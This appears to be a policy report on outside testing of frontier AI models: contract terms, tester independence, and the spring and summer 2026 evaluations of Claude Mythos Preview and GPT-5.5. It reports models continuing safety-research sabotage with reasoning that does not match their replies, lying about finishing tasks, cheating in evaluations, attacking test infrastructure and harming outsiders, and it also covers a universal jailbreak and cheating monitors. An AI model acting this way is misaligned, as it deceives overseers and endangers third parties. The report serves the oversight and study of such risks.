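OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Anyone would be able to train the model further, so OpenAI first did this itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to repeat these experiments, so the company asked reviewers to criticise its methods instead. That was a sensible use of their time, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it had done.

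METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) had a narrow scope. It covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini. After meeting the researchers, METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and the ninth may be one that METR considered only partly addressed.

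OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests. Some changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, because METR had pointed out that one test of spotting such errors might decide how the company classified the model. METR also asked what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as highly capable. OpenAI replied that it weighed all the evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

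For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave detailed help and where it only summarised. An expert can notice an omission that would ruin an experiment, even if no fixed set of questions covers it. But experts have to guess how a novice would cope, and may forget which steps they once found hard, so a controlled trial with novices would be better evidence of uplift. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the exercise in both products' system cards, but GPT-5's card contains no scores from the panel.

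### What the clauses allow

The first excerpt lets a partner use its work for research, teaching and academic publication. The use must not be commercial or disclose confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve every publication in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit refusals to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer. A company could therefore hold back an awkward report until after a launch without breaking the printed terms. The full agreements may contain limits that the excerpts leave out.

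The agreements define confidential information broadly, to include what the partner learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research, the partner's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. Partners could not publish those terms without permission, which helps explain why outsiders had known so little about them.

An unreleased model's output is also confidential, as is any work that a partner creates or discovers by using the model. This restriction applies only if the public does not have the model on the date the partner proposes to publish, so a launch lifts it from much of the work. However, the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. Suppose the bookshop hires a tester before it opens its chatbot to customers, and the early version she receives names the murderer in one answer out of five. The shop then retrains the chatbot and launches it. The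 public never got the version she tested, so her figure stays confidential unless the shop agrees to release it. The same would apply to a helpful-only model, so a partner needs OpenAI's permission to publish some of the most informative results about what a model can do.

Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. The duty can therefore last well past the testing of later models. When METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the duty still had about a year to run for information that OpenAI had given GPT-5's testers the previous summer. The same excerpt exempts noncommercial research from confidentiality if it uses a model version that OpenAI has made generally available.

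OpenAI does not say which partners signed which terms, so it is unclear who benefits from these concessions. The first excerpt uses the term "Supplier" for the tester and requires approval for every publication, while the one with the two-year limit uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". They probably come from different kinds of agreement. If so, a paid supplier may have neither the time limit nor the freedom to publish about public models.

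The two-year excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or court order, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts makes an exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator without being ordered to. Whistleblower law might protect such a person, but a small nonprofit would need a lawyer to determine whether it does.

METR's reports on GPT-5 and gpt-oss give some idea of how OpenAI has used its power of approval. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of either report, but did lead to one material edit in the gpt-oss report. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because it considers drafts confidential. The reference concerned the thresholds for high capability, the subject of the only urgent recommendation that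 OpenAI had not fully met. Readers know about the edit because METR disclosed it in a footnote. Two reports are a small sample, and if a company had blocked a third, the public would probably never have heard of it.

### Pay and independence

OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors with direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline because of their own policies. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result of an assessment. This rules out a fee for a favourable report, but it cannot remove a tester's interest in being hired again. Bug bounties instead reward testers for finding problems, but they would work badly for evaluating a model's abilities, because a tester paid only for alarming results would have a reason to exaggerate them.

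METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It relies mainly on donations, including some from UK AISI, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers and only for less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

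In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. An organisation with that much money can offend a company without running short of funds, but it would still lose access to that company's unreleased models, which donors cannot provide.

Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio seem to have published less about their finances and independence, but all three have published their own reports. OpenAI lists Apollo's report on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those it reviewed before publication. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes its scientists' assessment of a version without guardrails. OpenAI therefore sometimes lets partners discuss versions it has not released.

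An outside tester may also have a financial interest. The GPT-5 system card includes findings from Microsoft's red team, which used more than 70 specialists and almost a million automated conversations. The team concluded that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and sold products built on OpenAI's models.

### Terms at other companies

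Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published contract clauses like OpenAI's. Anthropic says on its transparency pages that eligible outside evaluators use settings under which it does not store their content. UK AISI had asked for something similar in 2024. Anthropic also says it may fund outside evaluations.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what appears to be Anthropic's policy at 50 per cent for third-party replication. The policy committed the company to publishing key material about its evaluations and consulting outside experts, but did not require anyone outside to repeat the tests.

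In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could begin operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop.

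According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. This gave METR considerably more freedom than it had under OpenAI's 2025 terms. But each company could remove private information about itself, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its information.

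METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though most careful authors would cut such claims anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a customer or regulator may want to know which company is doing worst.

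Other work in 2026 gave outsiders more access inside the companies. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

### The argument over developers' control

Critics of these arrangements worry more about unspoken pressure on testers than about open censorship. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that testing is voluntary and that future access depends on staying on good terms with the developer. Testers may therefore avoid findings or disclosures that could put their access at risk. METR's account of its pilot shows that such concerns influence a tester's choices even when the tester takes no money from the companies.

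In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object that developers largely choose who tests their models and set deadlines too short for testers to reach confident conclusions. Researchers without a contract are not bound by the approval clauses, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models on their own initiative risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

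More time before a launch would help with some of this, but METR raised a more fundamental objection when it tested GPT-5. Several of the dangers it tested for, such as theft of the model or sabotage inside the company, exist before release. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. Testing for these dangers has to begin during training or when employees first start using the model.

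The companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some control. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for wider access but acknowledges that supporting testers could strain a company's staff and that testers could leak proprietary information, though it calls a leak unlikely. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who appeared to have first-hand knowledge recalled how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was overhauling its systems.

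Outside testers are also targets for theft. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Later that year, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had then systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents may well make companies hesitate to give outside testers a helpful-only model.

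These are good reasons for companies to check who can use an unreleased model and to keep real secrets out of print, but much weaker reasons for them to have a general power to approve testers' conclusions. Four leading companies took part in METR's pilot without that power, so it can hardly be essential to protecting their secrets.

### Proposals for access, reports and funding

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, sets out the industry's position in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The forum expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims and supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them. Most later proposals would reduce this discretion.

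Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code does not explain what that means in practice, so *Expanding External Access* proposes a set of access levels to match the code's different standards. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has a related scheme. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four levels of assurance and requires deep, secure access to private information for an audit to be credible.

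A commenter in the earlier forum discussion suggested a simpler rule, under which at least one person at METR would get access to a model once ten people at the company could use it. This would address METR's complaint about timing better than guaranteeing access a fixed number of days before launch, because it would apply as soon as the company started using the model internally. But it would favour a single organisation, and a company could delay METR's access by restricting the model to nine employees.

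OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state in their reports what claim they tested, on which version and with which tools, how much computing power they used, and how they checked for misleading results. Its best example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

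OpenAI's list does not include who paid the tester or who had to approve the report. METR puts a note on independence at the top of its gpt-oss review, and other evaluators could easily do the same. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a broader proposal that evaluators maximise transparency by default and, where feasible, give enough detail for others to repeat the work. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to name everything the evaluators did not examine and explain how those gaps limit the conclusion. They would also confine each finding to the version and use that the evaluators tested.

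Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would make testers less dependent on any single company. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The plan describes charitable funding as unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million shows that donors can support one well-known organisation generously, but a new firm with no reputation can't count on that. If the companies also chose who received money from the common fund, however, testers would have to please all of them.

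### Legal protection and embedded testers

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported the idea and compared it with the protection that security researchers receive when they look for software flaws. A safe harbour would mainly help people who test models without a contract, who now rely on companies choosing not to close their accounts or threaten to sue them.

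Contracted testers need a different kind of protection, especially as they move inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication soon followed, and they fear that the practice will make testing on the companies' terms seem normal. Embedded testers could at least start earlier and see more than METR did with GPT-5. They would also learn more secrets, which would give a company more grounds to object to what they write.

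*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests settling these matters in the agreement before the work starts. The agreement could protect evaluators from legal liability as long as they follow the agreed methods and reporting process. It could also state that they keep any legal whistleblowing rights, including when the company's own channels fail. A tester would then know before signing whether she could take an urgent concern about an unreleased model to a regulator.

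## Spring 2026: two pre-release tests from access to publication

In spring 2026, UK AISI and several other outside teams tested two of the strongest models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later that month. UK AISI gave both models the same cyber tests, so readers can compare what the institute and the two developers published.

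### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview in four areas: cyber, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names METR, the research group Epoch AI, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. It also names Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model's welfare. Anthropic gave pre-release snapshots to further partners, whom it does not name, for open-ended testing "at their discretion". They chose their own methods for testing a subject set by Anthropic.

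Anthropic's own staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The card does not give the dates of outside access, but one team clearly ran short of time. It gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem that required five insights. Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find four. The team could run only a limited number of its slow experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a minimum. But Mythos Preview also tested its hypotheses poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, so it might have missed the fifth insight even with more time.

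The cyber testers had an early snapshot too. Anthropic does not name them, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes what appear to be the same tests. The hardest were cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without passwords and has to complete 32 steps, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database.

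Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, whereas Anthropic's card gives "over 10 hours", and neither explains the difference.

Anthropic also reports a study of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, again without naming the tester. UK AISI identified itself as the tester three weeks later in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The study's 297 scenarios cast the model as a research agent inside an AI company. Mythos Preview never began any sabotage. When the testers gave it a task history in which sabotage was already under way, an early checkpoint continued it 12 per cent of the time and a later one 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. In 65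 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it told the user did not match its reasoning. When asked, the model could usually tell the test scenarios from real use, so the absence of spontaneous sabotage in the tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

Andon Labs had access only to an earlier version of the model, which it found much more aggressive in business than Opus 4.6. In one simulation, the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies unless the competitor followed its pricing. Anthropic expected the final model to behave at least somewhat better, but said it regretted that it could not let Andon Labs test it.

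Anthropic gave testers much less discretion in its own biology exercise, guiding more than a dozen specialists through set scenarios with a helpful-only model and having them score its help from 0 to 4. It also published its warning thresholds. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. If at least a third of the experts gave it a 4, that would suggest it could help skilled groups make new ones. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

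In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at fewer than 1.8 errors. It gives no such thresholds for its outside partners' findings.

### Who tested GPT-5.5

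OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, names five outside organisations that tested the model's abilities and behaviour.

| Tester | Subject | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, with the system's biology filters off | 2 to 9 April |
| CAISI | Biology and cyber | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals | Not given |
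| UK AISI | Cyber abilities and safeguards | The same two kinds, for cyber abilities | Six hours to develop a jailbreak; otherwise not given |
| Irregular | Cyber | Not given | Not given |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A representative checkpoint of the final model and an earlier one | Not given |

SecureBio finished testing two weeks before the card came out. It ran fixed tests, and its scientists held open-ended conversations with the model. On tests of expert knowledge, the later checkpoint beat every human expert's score. On one test of the model as an agent, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. Turning off the filters had not removed the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. A checkpoint with reduced refusals would have helped. OpenAI gave CAISI one for its biology tests, but the card does not mention one for SecureBio.

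### CAISI's benchmarks and expert probing

CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help in biology to experts, not novices, in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no sign of a broad increase in ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, which does not rule out a narrow increase. GPT-5 was eight months old, so the comparison spans several releases.

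CAISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. The model did better than OpenAI's earlier models, but the card gives no scores. CAISI's specialists also tested it on their own tasks, including finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets. They saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming.

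The specialists worked with the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the launch version refused. This was sensible because a model trained not to refuse can score worse than the one customers get, as SecureBio had found with GPT-5.

The higher benchmark scores and the marginal improvement in expert probing may both be accurate. A benchmark measures what the model can do by itself, while an expert may gain little from help with tasks they can already do. But OpenAI does not report how many specialists took part or how they judged the improvement, so readers cannot tell how reliable the "marginal" finding is.

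### UK AISI's expert-level tasks

UK AISI reported two scores for expert-level cyber tasks. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@5 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in five attempts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 per cent on pass@1 and 90.5 per cent on pass@5, compared with 52.4 and 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

The pass@5 scores and their margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 at least once and GPT-5.4 solved 15. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5 and its attempts independent, a success rate of two in three would have given a pass@5 of 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6 per cent. The actual figure is lower because the model solved some tasks reliably and two not at all.

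Pass@5 is the better measure when an attacker can try again unnoticed, but pass@1 is better when one failure would alert the victim.

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had finished it. The result shows that the model can complete such an attack without help, but with so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model failed on a second range, which imitates an industrial control system.

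### Why the token limits matter

UK AISI let the model use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at an expert-level task and 100 million per attempt at a range. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and an agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or issues a command. These limits keep testing affordable, but an agent that reaches the limit fails even if it was about to succeed.

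UK AISI and Irregular had studied the effect in March. They reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which many criminals could afford.

Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. In one example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. The token count rises 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Finding the upper limit of a model's ability therefore soon becomes expensive,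 especially because testers have to repeat each task several times.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, and that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Both models did better with more tokens right up to the limit of 100 million, so their scores on the range are minimums, and an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

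Low token limits are still useful for measuring trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that limit the latest models succeed too often for the institute to estimate how long a task they can handle. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, it later found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a claim about how quickly AI's hacking ability doubles is hard to interpret without knowing the limit used.

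These results come mainly from hacking and programming, where an agent can check its own work. On a set of health questions, tokens beyond the usual limit made no difference. METR (2026) suggests reporting the plain score where more spending hardly changes it, and a measure that accounts for spending where more spending raises the score a lot.

### Irregular and Apollo Research

Irregular gave GPT-5.5 challenges that each test one hacking skill, and longer scenarios that combine several. The model solved all of the single-skill challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 98 per cent on simulated network attacks and 92 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 54 per cent on evading defences. It solved seven of the 11 longer scenarios, compared with five for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate across them was 26 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4.

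Irregular also measured cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On the longer scenarios, this cost fell by a factor of 2.7, about what the higher success rate alone would produce if the cost per attempt stayed the same. A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore expect to complete nearly three times as many attacks.

Irregular concluded that the model gives significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers in tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI's summary describes no trial in which people used the model, so this is an expert's inference from the model's own scores. The inference is plausible, but a novice might not know which targets to choose or how to stay hidden. Irregular itself found the model weak in operational security (keeping an attack and the attackers hidden).

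Apollo Research tested for deception, sabotage and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent, it scored 99.6 per cent. But in about half of those runs, the model's written output described the task as a possible alignment test, sometimes specifically a sandbagging test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

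On an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. It was also better at sabotage when tests called for it, and beat the human scores on all the hard sabotage tasks that people had tried. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the comparison models. Like CAISI's biology finding, this is relative to earlier models and does not establish how large the risk is.

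### The six-hour jailbreak and the unverified repair

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber ability, the level below "Critical", so it relied on safeguards to make a public release acceptable. These safeguards have much the same layers as ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards, with looser restrictions for verified security professionals.

For the safeguard test, OpenAI supplied a list of malicious cyber requests and UK AISI chose how to attack. With six hours of expert work, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every request, including when it worked as an agent over many turns.

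OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI does not describe the fault or explain why it did not supply a corrected version in time. The Decoder reports that the fault was in the deployed version, but OpenAI mentions a fault only in the version it provided for testing.

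OpenAI had some other evidence that its safeguards worked. In separate campaigns, outside experts attacked successive configurations, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". That claim does not cover the jailbreak UK AISI found in its own test. OpenAI's internal safety advisers judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company launched the model.

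The jailbreak may well have stopped working by then, but the testers who had found it could not confirm this or look for variations that might get past the repair. Repeating a known attack on a correctly configured system would probably take less than the six hours needed to develop it. A delay of a few days would have left time to repeat the attack and briefly search for variations.

Anthropic had less need to block conversations because it limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners. It used classifiers to monitor the partners' conversations without blocking any, so that trusted defenders could use the model's full abilities. This restriction on who can use the model protects the public only as long as the partners keep their access secure.

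### Different numbers for the same tests

Within two weeks of OpenAI's card, UK AISI published its own post on GPT-5.5, with higher scores than the card. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report the same expert-level figures from that post. In May, the institute reported another result for the range.

| Account of UK AISI's tests | GPT-5.5, expert tasks (single attempt) | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, expert tasks (single attempt) | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones |
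|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April | – | – | 73% | 3 in 10 |
| OpenAI's card, 23 April | 66.7% | 1 in 10 | – | – |
| AISI on GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder | 71.4% | 2 in 10 | 68.6% | 3 in 10 |
| AISI on trends, May | – | 3 in 10 | – | 6 in 10 |

On single attempts at expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 ranks behind Mythos Preview in OpenAI's card but ahead of it in the institute's later figures. If each score comes from five attempts at the same 21 tasks, or 105 attempts in all, GPT-5.5 rose from 70 successes to 75 and Mythos Preview fell from 77 to 72. The institute had already said that GPT-5.5's lead was within the margin of error, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

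OpenAI's card does not mention a second set of results, and The Decoder reports no explanation from the institute for the higher scores. AISI's May post also gives no reason for GPT-5.5's third score on the range, but it attributes Mythos Preview's new result to a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete the industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A test of an early checkpoint can therefore understate what a model with the same name will do a few weeks later.

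With only ten attempts, the same model could succeed once, twice or three times by chance. The differences do not change the institute's main conclusion that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack. But readers still need to know whether a later score replaces an earlier one or comes from a different version or set-up.

The card also has two editions, which differ on SecureBio's findings. In the PDF, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than the company's previous leading model against giving out knowledge that could be misused. The web edition instead describes their behaviour as consistent with models such as GPT-5.4, which removes the claim of improvement. But its update notice mentions only added information about safeguards for software developers.

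### What each party published

UK AISI published its own accounts of both models' cyber abilities and of the sabotage tests. CAISI left OpenAI to report its results on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did in two short passages with no scores. OpenAI's summaries of Irregular's and Apollo's work are much more detailed. Anthropic confirms that METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview and that it took their findings into account, but its section on their tests does not include those findings.

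Anthropic also published a separate report on the risks of Mythos Preview, with some passages removed. It promised to show the removed text to some outside reviewers and ask whether removing it was appropriate. This is a reasonable way to handle real secrets, provided the reviewers can publish their objections.

Neither card states how long UK AISI or CAISI had access, how many people worked on the tests, or whether the testers approved the developer's summary. OpenAI does not state whether UK AISI verified the repaired safeguards after launch. These omissions matter because a finding of "no broad increase" is much weaker evidence after two days of work than after a month.

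### The reports against proposed standards

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have filled some of these gaps. In their March study, AISI and Irregular asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. UK AISI's token limits appear in its post on Mythos Preview and in OpenAI's card. Anthropic's card mentions a token limit without giving the number. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's tests gives no limits.

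AISI later went further and asked evaluators to report a curve of performance against computing power. Such a curve shows whether the model was still improving when the test stopped, and helps readers judge what a richer attacker might achieve. AISI's post on Mythos Preview already had one for The Last Ones, showing the average number of steps completed at each level of spending. OpenAI's card gave only the overall result for the same kind of test, one success in ten.

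The card's account of CAISI's work follows only part of OpenAI's own playbook for outside evaluations. It identifies the kinds of checkpoint and the subjects, but leaves out the tools, computing power and checks for misleading results.

GovAI wants developers to report how well a jailbroken model performs in biology, and reporting this for cyber would also make sense. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every request, but does not say whether the answers were as good as those of an unprotected model.

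The reports do better at stating their limits. SecureBio said it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks, and UK AISI said its ranges lacked active defences. Kalkar and colleagues had asked for a complete list of such gaps.

Government institutes are also trying to agree on common practice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI published statements from the network's discussions in February and July 2026, the second after the meeting in Seoul. The February title refers to "international consensus" and the July title to "best practice", but both add "open questions", so the institutes do not present the standards as complete. It would be useful to add a rule that when a tester revises a result, the developer's card gives the new figure, its date and the reason for the change.

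## Summer 2026: models that acted outside the limits of the test

The spring tests showed that testers can miss an agent's abilities if they limit it too tightly. That summer, loose limits put people outside the tests at risk. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, UK AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had been trying to deceive strangers on the internet.

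### Cheating in UK AISI's cyber tests

On 21 July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is against the rules or outside the scope of the task. The tasks require hacking, so a model is allowed to break into the target machine, but breaking into the computer running the test counts as cheating.

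A separate language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and flagged cheating. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against ones that people had found. AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models. GPT-5.4 tried most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 per cent. AISI saw no clear link between ability and cheating, and suggested that training methods matter more. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to confirm it.

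The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for answers. When asked afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for it in 87 per cent.

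Cheating makes a score hard to interpret even when testers catch it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks but looks up ten of those 60 answers online. It scores 60 per cent if those ten count as successes and 50 per cent if they count as failures. If the testers drop them, it scores 50 out of 90, or 56 per cent. None of these scores is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the ten without looking them up. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which delays publication. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores.

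In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In response, AISI strengthened its own systems, but it kept giving agents open internet access in cyber tests. Four days after publishing the study, it began the runs in which agents targeted other people.

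### The alert and the review of 122 runs

The July evaluation was a routine test to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. UK AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is usual in capability evaluations. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

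On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and suggest changes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

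The institute responded quickly once alerted, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the institute's technical report that covers about 34 hours of the worst run. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation. The agent's use of Tor triggered its general security monitoring, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

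Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The breakdown by model below combines the institute's figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
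| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

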